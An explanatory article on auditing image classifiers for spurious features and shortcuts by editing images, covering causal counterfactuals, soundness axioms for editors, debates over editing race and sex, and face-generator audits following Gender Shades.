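# Editing images to test which features a vision model relies on

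## Spurious features and shortcuts in image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows. Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from a large collection of labelled photographs. Nobody writes down the rules a network uses to tell a cow from a horse, so people have to experiment to find out which properties of a picture affect the label. One way is to change a single property, keep the rest of the picture the same, and see whether the label changes.

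Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, tested whether image classifiers rely on backgrounds. They cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and pasted each one onto a scene picked at random from a set of ten. An ordinary network (a ResNet-18) labeled a jay on a beach "sea lion". Formby and colleagues chose that picture to illustrate the effect and don't report how the network labeled the original photograph, but its overall accuracy also fell, from 70.22% on ordinary test photographs to 57.23% on the pasted ones. Crude pasting may account for part of the drop.

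In *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), the network ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph "dog sled". After an image generator turned the huskies in front of the sled into schnauzers, the network no longer labelled it correctly, perhaps because few schnauzers pulled sleds in its training photographs.

### Labels, confidence and test scores

A classifier computes a score $s_k$ for every category $k$ on its list. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

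$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The model predicts the category with the largest $p_k$, and $p_k$ is its *confidence* in category $k$. The word is a little misleading, since a network can assign 0.99 to a wrong answer. Confidence is still useful in experiments because it can change when the label doesn't. If an edit lowers the confidence in "dog sled" from 0.95 to 0.55, the label stays the same, and so does accuracy, the share of pictures the model labels correctly. Prabhu and colleagues therefore record the change in confidence in the correct category as well as the change in accuracy.

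An *attribute* is a property of an image that a person can name, such as the background, the colour of an animal's fur or a person's apparent age. A *spurious feature* is an attribute that correlates with the correct label in the training data but does not make the label correct. For example, most cows in photographs stand on grass, but the label "cow" is correct only if the animal's body is in the image, whether or not there is grass.

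A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses spurious features, works on ordinary test data and fails when those features no longer correlate with the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term in this sense, applying it to a range of failures that researchers had mostly treated as separate. Its simplest demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on these pictures did very well on new ones with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use their location and ignore their shape.

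In that experiment, a network could have passed the ordinary test using at least three different rules. It could go by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules give the right answer on pictures with the usual layout, so even a perfect score on those pictures does not show which one the network uses. Most tests in machine learning have the same problem, because developers usually split one pool of data at random into a training set and a test set, and features that occur together in one also occur together in the other. Which rule counts as the intended one is a human judgement, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. People expect a classifier of stars and moons to go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the intended rule.

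A test set of this kind can also give the shortcut a higher score. For example, if it has 500 cows and 500 camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand, a rule that uses only the ground scores 95%. A rule that uses the animal's body and errs on 8% of pictures, whatever the ground, scores 92%. If half of each species were on each kind of ground, the ground rule would drop to 50% while the body rule would stay at 92%.

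*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) produced the same reversal in a real network. The researchers assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 JPEG settings, then recompressed each photograph with either its category's setting or a random one. People hardly notice the traces these settings leave. Because 1,000 categories share 22 settings, the setting can only narrow a photograph's category to about 45 candidates. As the researchers raised the probability of using the category's setting, accuracy rose on test photographs compressed by the same scheme. On the original test photographs, accuracy did not fall noticeably when the probability was low, but it did when the probability was high. A team that tested only on photographs compressed by the same scheme would have picked the network that relied most on compression as its best.

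Teams generally choose between versions of a model by comparing them on a held-out validation set, which usually comes from the same pool as the training and test data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a shortcut can go unnoticed during development. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. "Clever Hans effect" is one of several names that different research communities use for much the same problem, and Delzer and Bender complain that these communities seldom cite one another.

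### Correlation in the data, reliance in the model

A spurious correlation in a dataset can be found by counting images, without a model. A trained model relies on the spurious feature if its output depends on that feature. CelebA, a widely used set of celebrity portraits, contains few blond men, but this doesn't show whether a given hair-colour classifier uses apparent gender. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use hair colour and apparent gender as a test case in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, strengthening or weakening the correlation by choosing which portraits to keep.

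The same correlation can become a shortcut for one network and not for another. The network that learned the position of the stars and moons was fully connected, meaning that each unit receives the whole picture and can treat each location differently. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, which Geirhos and colleagues note would have prevented that shortcut. When several cues predict the label, networks also tend to rely on simple ones that are easy to learn, such as a texture or a watermark. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) states that researchers still do not know which correlations a network captures in training, or how it captures them.

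A vision model does not always rely on a feature that correlates with its target. Seals in wildlife photographs mostly lie on sand, rock or ice, and a detector could easily come to depend on those backgrounds. The detector in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) apparently did not. The researchers placed 44 seals in 15 settings each, including offices and cityscapes, and the detector missed the seal in only 42 of the 660 composites. Most of the misses were on beaches, rocks and snow, where the scenery sometimes hid parts of the animal.

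To measure how a network's reliance on a feature grows with the feature's correlation to a category, an experimenter has to control that correlation. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the experimenters put a coloured square in the corner of some training pictures of dogs, varied the share from 0% to 100% in 17 steps, and trained a new network at each step. They then added the square to test pictures of ships. If this changed a network's classification from "ship" to "dog", the network was relying on the square, which counting squares in the training set could not have shown. Stojnić and colleagues planted correlations between compression and category, and found that sensitivity to compression rose steadily with the strength of the correlation. They also measured the correlation already present in ImageNet. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association),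 JPEG settings and categories score 0.047 in the usual version and 0.067 in a larger one. Both associations are very weak, but networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive. Small differences in training recipes weaken that comparison, so the planted correlations are better evidence.

Nobody has surveyed shortcuts across the models now in use, so the evidence consists mainly of many individual cases. Delzer and Bender call spurious correlations common across popular datasets and list a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, another that recognised wolves by snow, and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues doubted that larger and more varied training data would remove shortcuts, and later work has largely supported them. Bender and colleagues cite pathology models, trained on vast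 collections of tissue images, that encode which scanner or laboratory a slide came from. Photographic settings are also associated with subject matter in LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images, where pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Such traces fall outside the definition of an attribute because nobody looking at the picture could name them, so an experimenter who edits only nameable properties will not find them.

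### Image generators, CLIP and models that answer questions

An *image generator* is a model trained on existing pictures to produce new ones. Two types matter for editing. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. One turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the other learns to tell such pictures from real photographs. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to pictures, so it can turn pure noise into a clean picture, usually guided by a text description. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion as the dominant approach to image generation. Both types can also alter an existing photograph, which makes them useful for testing classifiers.

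*CLIP*, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for the text, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. CLIP learned this from pictures and their captions on the web. To use it as a classifier, one writes a short text for each category ("a photo of a cow") and takes the best match, so the categories can change without retraining. CLIP can still rely on spurious features. *From What to How* (2025) reports more than 220 failure cases in CLIP models, which fall into four recurring kinds, including spurious visual correlations. CLIP was less affected by these correlations than simple classifiers trained on fixed labels, but did much worse with ambiguous words and with writing inside the picture.

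The term *vision-language model* covers any model that handles images and text together, including CLIP, but it often means a model that takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. Such a model usually joins an image network to a large language model, so it can answer from the question alone, a shortcut that a plain classifier cannot take. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (2025) reports that in one test of spatial understanding, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Training a model on data with the same regularities raised its score by 20.4 points with images and by 18.8 points without them.

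### Sorting photographs and editing them

To expose a shortcut, an investigator needs pictures in which the usual correlation breaks. One can look for such pictures or make them.

CounterAnimals contains photographs of animals against their usual background (the "easy" group) and photographs of the same species against an unusual one (the "hard" group). The version in *SwordBench* (2026) has 125 polar bears on snow and 109 on grass or other greenery. Because the photographs are real, they contain no artifacts from image generators. But only some combinations of animal and background can be found in real photographs, and the two groups may differ in more than the background. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi found that CLIP mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the proportion they could attribute to the background was almost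 the same in both groups, at 6.23% and 7.26%. In most of its mistakes, CLIP confused similar-looking animals, for example by labelling a jaguar as a cheetah, and for some species the animals stood in different poses in the two groups.

In principle, editing lets each picture serve as its own comparison. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 different settings, producing 33,000 pictures. One CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 percentage points. It barely changed for some categories and fell by more than 50 points for others.

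If the background explains so few of CLIP's mistakes on the sorted photographs, a loss of nearly 24 points from new backgrounds is surprisingly large. The analysis of the sorted photographs may have missed some of the background's influence, because it relied on heatmaps of the regions that contributed most to CLIP's score. A heatmap centred on the animal does not rule out that a familiar background would have changed the prediction. The edits may also have caused some of the loss by changing more than the background. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) compares pictures before and after edits by three current editors, Gemini, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2. Even edits aimed at one object, such as replacing a red bus with a yellow taxi, also altered viewpoint, shadows, reflections and colours elsewhere in the scene.

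## Edited images as causal interventions

Because an editor may alter more than it was asked to, an auditor who blames a model's new answer on the background, or on any other attribute $A$, needs an argument with four premises:

1. The edit changes $A$.
2. The edit changes nothing else that affects the model.
3. The correct label stays the same.
4. The model's output changes.

If changing only attribute $A$ of an image changes a model's output, then $A$ affects the output, and the change in output is the size of the effect. Changing an image in this way is an *attribute edit*, and the result is a *counterfactual image*. The auditor treats it as showing how the original would look if only $A$ were different. The two images form a *matched pair*. An *audit* is a planned set of attribute edits used to estimate how much a model's output depends on given attributes.

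The causal conclusion holds whether or not the edit changes the correct label. Turning a cow into a horse, for example, changes a classifier's output, as it should. If the edit leaves the correct label unchanged, an auditor can call the new output a mistake.

If the editor fails to change $A$, the output stays the same and the model looks robust even though it hasn't been tested. If the editor also changes something else, the measured effect can be too large or too small. Generators often make such extra changes, because attributes that occurred together in their training pictures tend to change together. Side effects that the model ignores, such as a cloud in a slightly different place, don't affect the result, but the auditor seldom knows in advance which ones those are.

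A classifier is in one respect easier to experiment on than a patient, because an auditor can show it both the original image and the edited one. A medical trial compares different people, since nobody can both take a drug and not take it. A trained network with fixed settings also gives the same answer to the same image every time.

### The average treatment effect

Let $x_i$ be an original picture, $x_i'$ its edited version and $f$ a number computed from the model's output, such as its confidence in the correct category, or 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The effect of the edit on one pair is $f(x_i') - f(x_i)$. Over $n$ pairs, the *average treatment effect* is the mean of these differences:

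$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x_i') - f(x_i)\bigr]$$

An auditor who only sorts existing photographs has to use a different quantity, the mean of $f$ over photographs with $A$ minus its mean over photographs without $A$. The two quantities agree if the groups are alike in everything else that affects the model's output, but groups of real photographs rarely are.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a classifier recognises huskies well when they wear a collar (5% errors) and badly when they don't (30% errors), and that it ignores the ground. Huskies photographed on snow rarely wear collars, while huskies photographed on grass usually do:

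| | With collar | Without collar | Errors in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 photographs on snow | 20 (1 error) | 80 (24 errors) | 25% |
| 100 photographs on grass | 80 (4 errors) | 20 (6 errors) | 10% |

Matched pairs of original and edited photographs show that snow doesn't lower the classifier's accuracy, although accuracy is 15 points lower on snow in the sorted photographs. If an editor replaces the snow with grass and leaves the dogs alone, the classifier still makes 25 errors on those photographs, so the average treatment effect of the ground is zero. If the editor removes the collars from the 100 dogs that wear one, errors rise from 5 to 30. A team that relied on the sorted photographs would collect more photographs of huskies on snow, although it needs more of huskies without collars.

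*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case of this kind. In portraits of parliamentarians, hair length was correlated with skin tone, and errors that seemed to be caused by skin tone had other causes.

In the example, sorting by collar as well as by ground would also have given the right answer. Regression does this for many attributes at once, by fitting the model's error $e_i$ on picture $i$ as a sum:

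$$e_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if picture $i$ has attribute $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Balakrishnan and colleagues list the conditions under which $\beta_j$ equals the average treatment effect of attribute $j$. A sum of this form must fit reasonably well, include every relevant attribute, and leave out any attribute that $j$ influences, because that attribute would absorb part of the effect. They add that an experimenter can never be completely sure of meeting these conditions. A good edit helps most with the second condition, because the two pictures share every attribute the edit leaves alone, including those nobody labeled.

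Effects in opposite directions can also cancel in an average. If an edit corrects the model's label on 5 pictures out of 100 and spoils it on 5 others, accuracy stays the same, but the *flip rate*, the share of matched pairs on which the predicted label changes, is at least 10%. Audits often report it alongside *attribute sensitivity*, how much the output changes on average across images when an attribute is edited.

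### Changing the picture or changing the world

Balakrishnan and colleagues say their method can answer whether an algorithm would have made the same mistake "if the same person had had a different skin color". However, their experiment changes a picture rather than a person. This difference matters little when the edit changes the ground under a husky, but it does matter when one attribute influences others.

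Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, use age and hair colour as their example. Getting older turns hair grey, so two questions about age have different causal graphs. (An arrow means that one thing affects another.)

```
Image-level:   apparent age ──► image ──► model's output
               hair colour ───► image

World-level:   age ──► image ──► model's output
               age ──► hair colour ──► image
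```

An *image-level* counterfactual is the original picture with some of its pixels changed. To make a person look older, for example, an editor can add wrinkles without changing the hair. This tests whether the model responds to those signs of age. A *world-level* counterfactual is the picture a camera would have taken had the person been older. Their hair, dress, posture and setting might then differ too. This tests whether the person would have received a different output.

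Suppose a classifier labels anyone with grey hair "retired" and ignores everything else, and suppose ageing turns 40% of brown-haired people grey. Image-level edits that age only the skin of brown-haired people flip none of the labels. World-level edits, which also turn the hair grey where ageing would, flip 40% of them. Both results are correct, and the world-level figure shows how the classifier will treat people as they age. Finding the cue behind the label requires image-level edits, including one that changes only the hair.

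Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, make the same distinction mathematically. A *partial* intervention changes one cause of the image and holds the others at their old values, while an *atomic* intervention changes one variable and lets the others update according to the causal model. A partial intervention is normally the right kind for an audit of spurious features.

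Changing one feature while holding everything else fixed can produce odd pictures, such as a very old face under a teenager's hair. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) warns that editors that ignore causal relations can give unrealistic results. Audits are partly meant to break up familiar combinations, but a model's response to a combination that never occurs outside the laboratory may reveal little about the errors it makes in use.

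### Building the causal graph into the generator

To produce world-level counterfactuals, a generator has to represent what causes what. Pan and Bareinboim use a *structural causal model*, in which each variable is computed from its direct causes and some random input. Their model first generates named attributes such as age, gender and hair colour, then computes the pixels from those attributes and all unnamed factors. They prove two negative results about such models.

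Pictures and their labels alone almost never determine the counterfactual. In the illustration, 20% of the young people and 40% of the old have grey hair. Ageing may cause grey hair, or some background factor may make people both old and grey, in which case editing age should not change the hair. Generators built on either assumption reproduce the data exactly, but when they make a brown-haired young man old, the one that assumes ageing causes grey hair turns his hair grey 40% of the time, and the other never does.

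Knowing the causal graph narrows the answer to a range. Suppose 20 of 100 young people have grey hair, and 40 of the 100 would have it if they were old. If all 20 who are already grey stayed grey, 20 of the other 80 would turn grey, or 25%. If none of the 20 stayed grey, 40 of the other 80 would turn grey, or 50%. The data and the graph allow any figure from 25% to 50%.

Unlabelled features are harder to check. Suppose half the people at every age are smiling. One generator keeps each person's expression when it changes their age, and another reverses it, so smiling faces become serious and serious faces smile. Both generate the same distribution of individual images, so we can't tell them apart from photographs of different people, however many we have.

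Pan and Bareinboim therefore settle for a weaker guarantee. The user names a *care set*, the attributes that matter, and the generator must keep their probabilities within the range that the data and the graph allow. The guarantee places no limits on features outside the care set. Any generator that fits the data and is consistent with the graph meets this standard.

Pan and Bareinboim tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits, where they controlled the causes. Digits of 5 and above were mostly red, but the digit did not cause the colour. Larger digits did make a blue bar at the top of the picture less likely. If a red 3 with a bar is changed to a 6, it should therefore stay red, and the bar should disappear with a probability of at least 0.66. An ordinary generator conditioned on labels tended to change the colour, because it had learned the correlation between digit and colour. A generator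 that treated digit, colour and bar as independent kept both the colour and the bar. Their own generator kept the colour, and over four runs the rate at which it removed the bar stayed within the permitted range.

They count the kept bar as a failure, but it is the right result for the image-level question, since that generator changed only the digit. An auditor who used a causally faithful generator without noticing that it also changes the bar could credit the digit with an effect that came from the bar. The method also depends on someone drawing the correct causal graph, which is easy for ageing and grey hair but harder for a street scene.

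### Checking an editor without the true answer

Nobody can photograph the same person at 30 and at 70 on the same day, so an editor's output usually has no true picture to be compared with. Monteiro and colleagues instead test properties that any counterfactual must have. They take these from the work of Judea Pearl and others on the logic of causal models, which proved that the properties hold in every such model. Write $f(x, a, a')$ for the editor's output when it receives picture $x$ with attributes $a$ and a request for attributes $a'$. The three *soundness axioms* are:

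- *Effectiveness*: the new picture has the requested attributes. If $\mathrm{Pa}$ reads the attributes off a picture, $\mathrm{Pa}(f(x,a,a')) = a'$.
- *Composition*: asking for the attributes the picture already has changes nothing, so $f(x,a,a) = x$.
- *Reversibility*: editing there and back returns the original, so $f(f(x,a,a'),a',a) = x$. This holds where picture and attributes together fix everything else about the scene.

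The axioms apply directly to the premises of an audit. Effectiveness tests whether the edit changed $A$ and, if one also measures the other labelled attributes, whether they stayed the same. Composition measures the damage that the editing process does by itself. Auditors use the same idea as a *reconstruction control*, in which they pass the original image through the editing pipeline without changing any attribute and check whether the model's output changes.

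To measure effectiveness, Monteiro and colleagues train a second classifier to read the attributes. For the other two axioms, they compute a pixel distance between the original and the result. On coloured digits, a baseline that generated a new picture with the requested attributes, without using the original, scored a distance of 19.04. A variational autoencoder (a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it) scored 5.98 after one empty edit but 17.36 after ten, by which point it had almost entirely lost the original.

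Improving accuracy on one axiom often reduces accuracy on another. Monteiro and colleagues edited celebrity portraits to add or remove a smile, varying how many of the generator's 42 internal variables they carried over from the original. With all 42, an edit that requested no change moved the picture by a distance of only 3.66, but the smile matched the request less reliably (a score of 0.848 out of 1). With 8, the smile score rose to 0.933 and the distance to 20.89.

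Correlated training data does more damage. When the researchers tied each digit closely to its own hue, one generator's average error in hue after a change of digit rose from 1.5% to 14.2% of the colour scale. Drawing the hue at random for 1% of the training pictures cut the error to 3.9%, and resampling the data to break the correlation cut it to 3.1%. The classifier used to measure the attributes can learn the same shortcut. It identified 90.67% of digits when trained on the correlated data with 1% random hues, against 99.18% when trained on uncorrelated data. A biased classifier may therefore rate a biased editing model too highly, although in this experiment the bias hardly changed the models' ranking.

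The scores need to be read together because, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out, a program that always returns the original picture gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility but is useless as an editor. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter check, which compares several edits made one after another with the same edits made at once. Some current editors do not fit this scheme. Many diffusion models use *guidance*, which pushes the picture harder towards the requested attributes, and *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits composition for such models as ill-defined.

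An edit can satisfy all three axioms perfectly and still be wrong, because the axioms hold in every causal model, including incorrect ones. For example, the generator that reverses every smile when it changes the age produces the requested age, leaves the picture alone when asked for no change, and restores the original smile when it changes the age back. A person comparing the two pictures would see the reversed smile immediately, but might not notice a small change in camera angle or colour balance.

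### The objection about race and sex

Premise 2 assumes that an attribute can change while everything else stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that assuming this about sex and race mistakes what those categories are.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main case is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap vanished within departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments with few places. The usual causal diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another that runs through choice of department. To isolate the direct arrow, one imagines changing an applicant's sex while holding the department fixed. This assumes *modularity*, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that can be altered without disturbing the rest.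 They deny that sex works this way. On their view, part of what being a man or a woman means in this society is that mathematics counts as a male subject. This association is *constitutive* of the category, as Sunday Mass is of Catholicism, and so isn't a separate effect.

They use Catholicism as an example. One can easily describe a Catholic who skips Mass and see how an employer responds, but the response does not reveal the effect of being Catholic apart from Mass. Mass and the Pope are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so the two cannot be separated in this way. They compare this to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion and tells you little about water.

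The objection applies to experiments as well as diagrams. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, introduces the method with an experiment in which science faculty judged identical résumés headed "John" or "Jennifer" and favoured John. Shukla describes the reasoning as "holding all factors constant while changing desired attributes". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of such studies make the same mistake. They accept that an experimenter can change one person's features and record the response, but they don't accept that the difference in responses isolates the effect of sex.

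Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what an experimenter changes when they change a person's race. If races do not exist, as sceptics hold, there is nothing to change. If a race is a social position made by history and unequal power, an experimenter cannot change it for one person and leave that history as it was. Race is easy to change on its own only if it is a biological trait, a view they regard as scientifically outdated. They add that the meaning of "the same person, but of another race" depends on which imagined world is judged most similar to ours, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

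The usual reply is that an audit changes the cues people perceive, not the person. Kasirzadeh and Smart attribute a version of this reply to Kusner and colleagues, who proposed treating "race perception" as what an experiment alters. Balakrishnan and colleagues make a similar argument. Their faces are synthetic, so there is no person whose race or gender could change. By "gender" they mean what a casual observer would report on seeing the picture, as when observers call the *Venus of Milo* female.

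The reply works as a defence of the measurement because a classifier receives only pixels. If an edit darkens the skin in a portrait and changes nothing else the classifier uses, any change in the output is a response to the darker skin, whatever race is. The objection is also weak against edits to backgrounds, since snow is the same thing whether or not a husky is in the picture.

But the reply gives up the claim that many readers want from such audits, because the result is now about skin tone, face shape or hairstyle, and someone has to decide which of these cues stand for the category. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the reply for this reason, since people disagree about what perceiving race consists in. Suppose one audit changes skin tone alone and finds no effect, while another changes skin tone and hair texture together and finds a large one. Both experiments may be sound, but neither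 can settle which one measured "the effect of race". Holding hair fixed makes the comparison cleaner but may remove one of the ways race shows in a photograph. The audits also don't show whether the classifier would have treated a real person differently, which is a world-level question.

Kasirzadeh and Smart ask researchers to state which account of the category they adopt, what they hold fixed and why, and what they lose by turning the category into a variable. In an image audit, that means researchers list which cues they edited and which they left alone, and describe a null result as a finding about the edited cues.

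## Edits made inside a face generator

Researchers have edited faces mostly to test two kinds of program: those that label a face "male" or "female", and those that decide whether two pictures show the same person. The work on gender labels began with a test that involved no editing. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They called the collection the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, sorted it by gender and by skin type (on a six-point scale that dermatologists use), and ran it through the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered in 2017. The error rates, in percent, were:

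| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but at least 61% of each classifier's errors. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality. They found the same pattern. They warned that darker skin might not be the whole cause, since it may be correlated with face shapes or styles of hair and dress that were rare in the classifiers' training data.

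Sorted photographs can't separate these causes, so Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tried to isolate skin tone by editing it in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. The team, mainly from IBM, tested IBM's own classifier on a close copy of the benchmark. Nearly all the variation in skin tone was in brightness, so they could lighten or darken a face with a simple formula. Lightening the portraits of 212 dark-skinned women corrected the gender label for 5 of them, or for 9 with a slower and more realistic method. Darkening the portraits of 296 light-skinned women made a correct label wrong for none or 2 of them, depending on the method. They call the effect minimal, which is fair for the group as a whole, but the classifier had mislabelled only about 33 of the 212 women, and the realistic method corrected more than a quarter of those errors.

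Of the 33 mislabelled women, 29 had short hair. The next step would have been to lengthen the hair and change nothing else, but a brightness formula can't do that, and Muthukumar and colleagues did not attempt it. Two years later, Balakrishnan and colleagues found a way to do it using computer-generated faces.

### Moving along a latent direction

A GAN turns a list of numbers, called a *latent code*, into a picture. Balakrishnan and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a public GAN trained on portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. A small change to the code usually makes a small change to the face. A *latent direction* is a direction in the space of codes along which mainly one attribute of the face changes.

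To find such directions, the researchers drew 5,000 codes at random and generated a face from each. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small jobs, to rate every face for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling and hair length, and for how fake it looked. Five people answered each question. An existing classifier could have rated the faces more cheaply, but if it had learned to infer gender from hair, its mistakes would have distorted the directions.

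For each attribute $j$, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the rating from the code $z$:

$$\hat a_j = n_j \cdot z + b_j$$

Here $n_j$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the code, and $b_j$ is a constant. The codes for which the formula gives a neutral value form a *hyperplane*, the equivalent of a flat sheet in a space of many dimensions. For hair length, codes on one side of the hyperplane give longer hair than neutral, and codes on the other side give shorter hair. The weights $n_j$ are the hyperplane's *normal*, which points at right angles to it, so adding a multiple of $n_j$ to a code raises or lowers the predicted rating with the smallest possible change to the code.

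The shortest change to a code that alters one attribute can also alter another. For example, suppose a code has only two numbers, the normal for hair length is $n_h = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the normal for apparent gender is $n_g = (0, 1)$, with higher values for more feminine faces. Adding $n_h$ to a code raises the hair score by $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$ and the gender score by 0.6. Similarly, shortening the hair in StyleGAN2 made faces look more masculine. Researchers call this *entanglement*.

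Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced it by *orthogonalisation*, which makes each direction perpendicular to the normals of all the other attributes. With two attributes, one subtracts from the hair direction the part that points along the gender normal:

$$\tilde n_h = n_h - \frac{n_h \cdot n_g}{n_g \cdot n_g}\, n_g = (0.8, 0.6) - 0.6\,(0, 1) = (0.8, 0)$$

A step of $(1.25, 0)$ along the new direction raises the hair score by 1 and does not change the gender score. In the generated faces, apparent gender no longer visibly changed with hair length. Orthogonalisation made little difference to skin colour, because the skin-colour normal was already almost perpendicular to the others.

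The corrected step in the example has a length of 1.25, compared with 1 for the original. The step gets longer as the two normals get closer to parallel, and a longer step moves the code further from those the generator normally receives. If the normals were exactly parallel, the subtraction would remove the hair direction entirely. The method also corrects only for attributes that people have rated, and only as far as a linear formula describes them.

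### A thousand grids of faces

Each test grid started from a random code. The researchers moved it to the point where gender, skin colour and hair length were all neutral, then stepped both ways along the directions for gender and skin colour. For hair length, they used the neutral point, which gave medium-length hair, and stepped only towards shorter hair. This gave eight faces, one for every combination of pale or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. They made 1,000 grids, or 8,000 faces.

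A step of the same size can change one face a lot and another only a little, so people rated the new faces as well. In one grid, raters saw a man where the generator should have produced a woman. Balakrishnan and colleagues always took the raters' answer as the correct label, so the generator's failures did not count as the classifier's errors. The two rounds together covered 13,000 faces, with eight questions per face and five answers per question. That made 520,000 ratings, which cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each.

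They then removed faces that looked fake or fell near the middle of the scales for gender, skin colour or hair length, which left 5,713. Removing children and teenagers, who are absent from parliaments, reduced the set to 5,335. These removals made many grids incomplete, and the analysis compares error rates between groups of faces instead of comparing the faces within each matched pair.

The researchers trained two ResNet-50 gender classifiers, one on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a collection of portraits with a more even balance of race, gender and age. They avoided commercial systems because a company can change its system without notice. On their copy of the parliamentary portraits, both networks made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial classifiers had. On the synthetic faces, the networks had higher error rates for women with shorter hair, but changing skin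 tone had no consistent effect. For example, error rates for women with longer hair were about the same whether their skin was light or dark.

If the grids had changed only the intended features, the difference in error rates would have been a good estimate of the average treatment effect. Because some unintended changes remained, the researchers also fitted a logistic regression that predicted errors from 17 yes-or-no descriptions of the face. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant coefficients, while those for skin colour were negligible. In the sorted portraits, errors had seemed to depend on gender and skin tone.

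A team that relied on the parliamentary portraits would add dark-skinned women to its training data, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues, based on their own results, recommend adding more long-haired men and short-haired women of all races, and more children, teenagers and possibly older people.

Their regression is weaker evidence on skin tone than it looks, because it models the error rate as a sum of separate contributions from each feature. They report that error rates for combinations of skin colour and hair length do not follow such a sum. If darker skin raised errors for one hair length and lowered them for another, its average contribution could be close to zero.

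The edits also changed features they were not meant to change. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, although facial hair was among the rated attributes. A beard makes a face easier to label as male, which may be why longer hair did not raise the error rate for men. Turning a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman tended to add earrings. The researchers noticed the earrings only after collecting the ratings, so the regression could not account for them. If the classifiers used earrings as a sign of a woman, the earrings would have lowered the error rate for dark-skinned women in the grids and could have hidden some effect of skin tone.

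### What remains of the Gender Shades gap

None of this changes the error rates in *Gender Shades*. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled about one in five of the darker-skinned women in the benchmark, whichever cue misled it, and learning that her hair caused the error does not help a woman who was mislabelled. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites tests of face recognition, a related task, in which the US standards institute NIST also found large gaps between real demographic groups, with false positive rates that differed by orders of magnitude.

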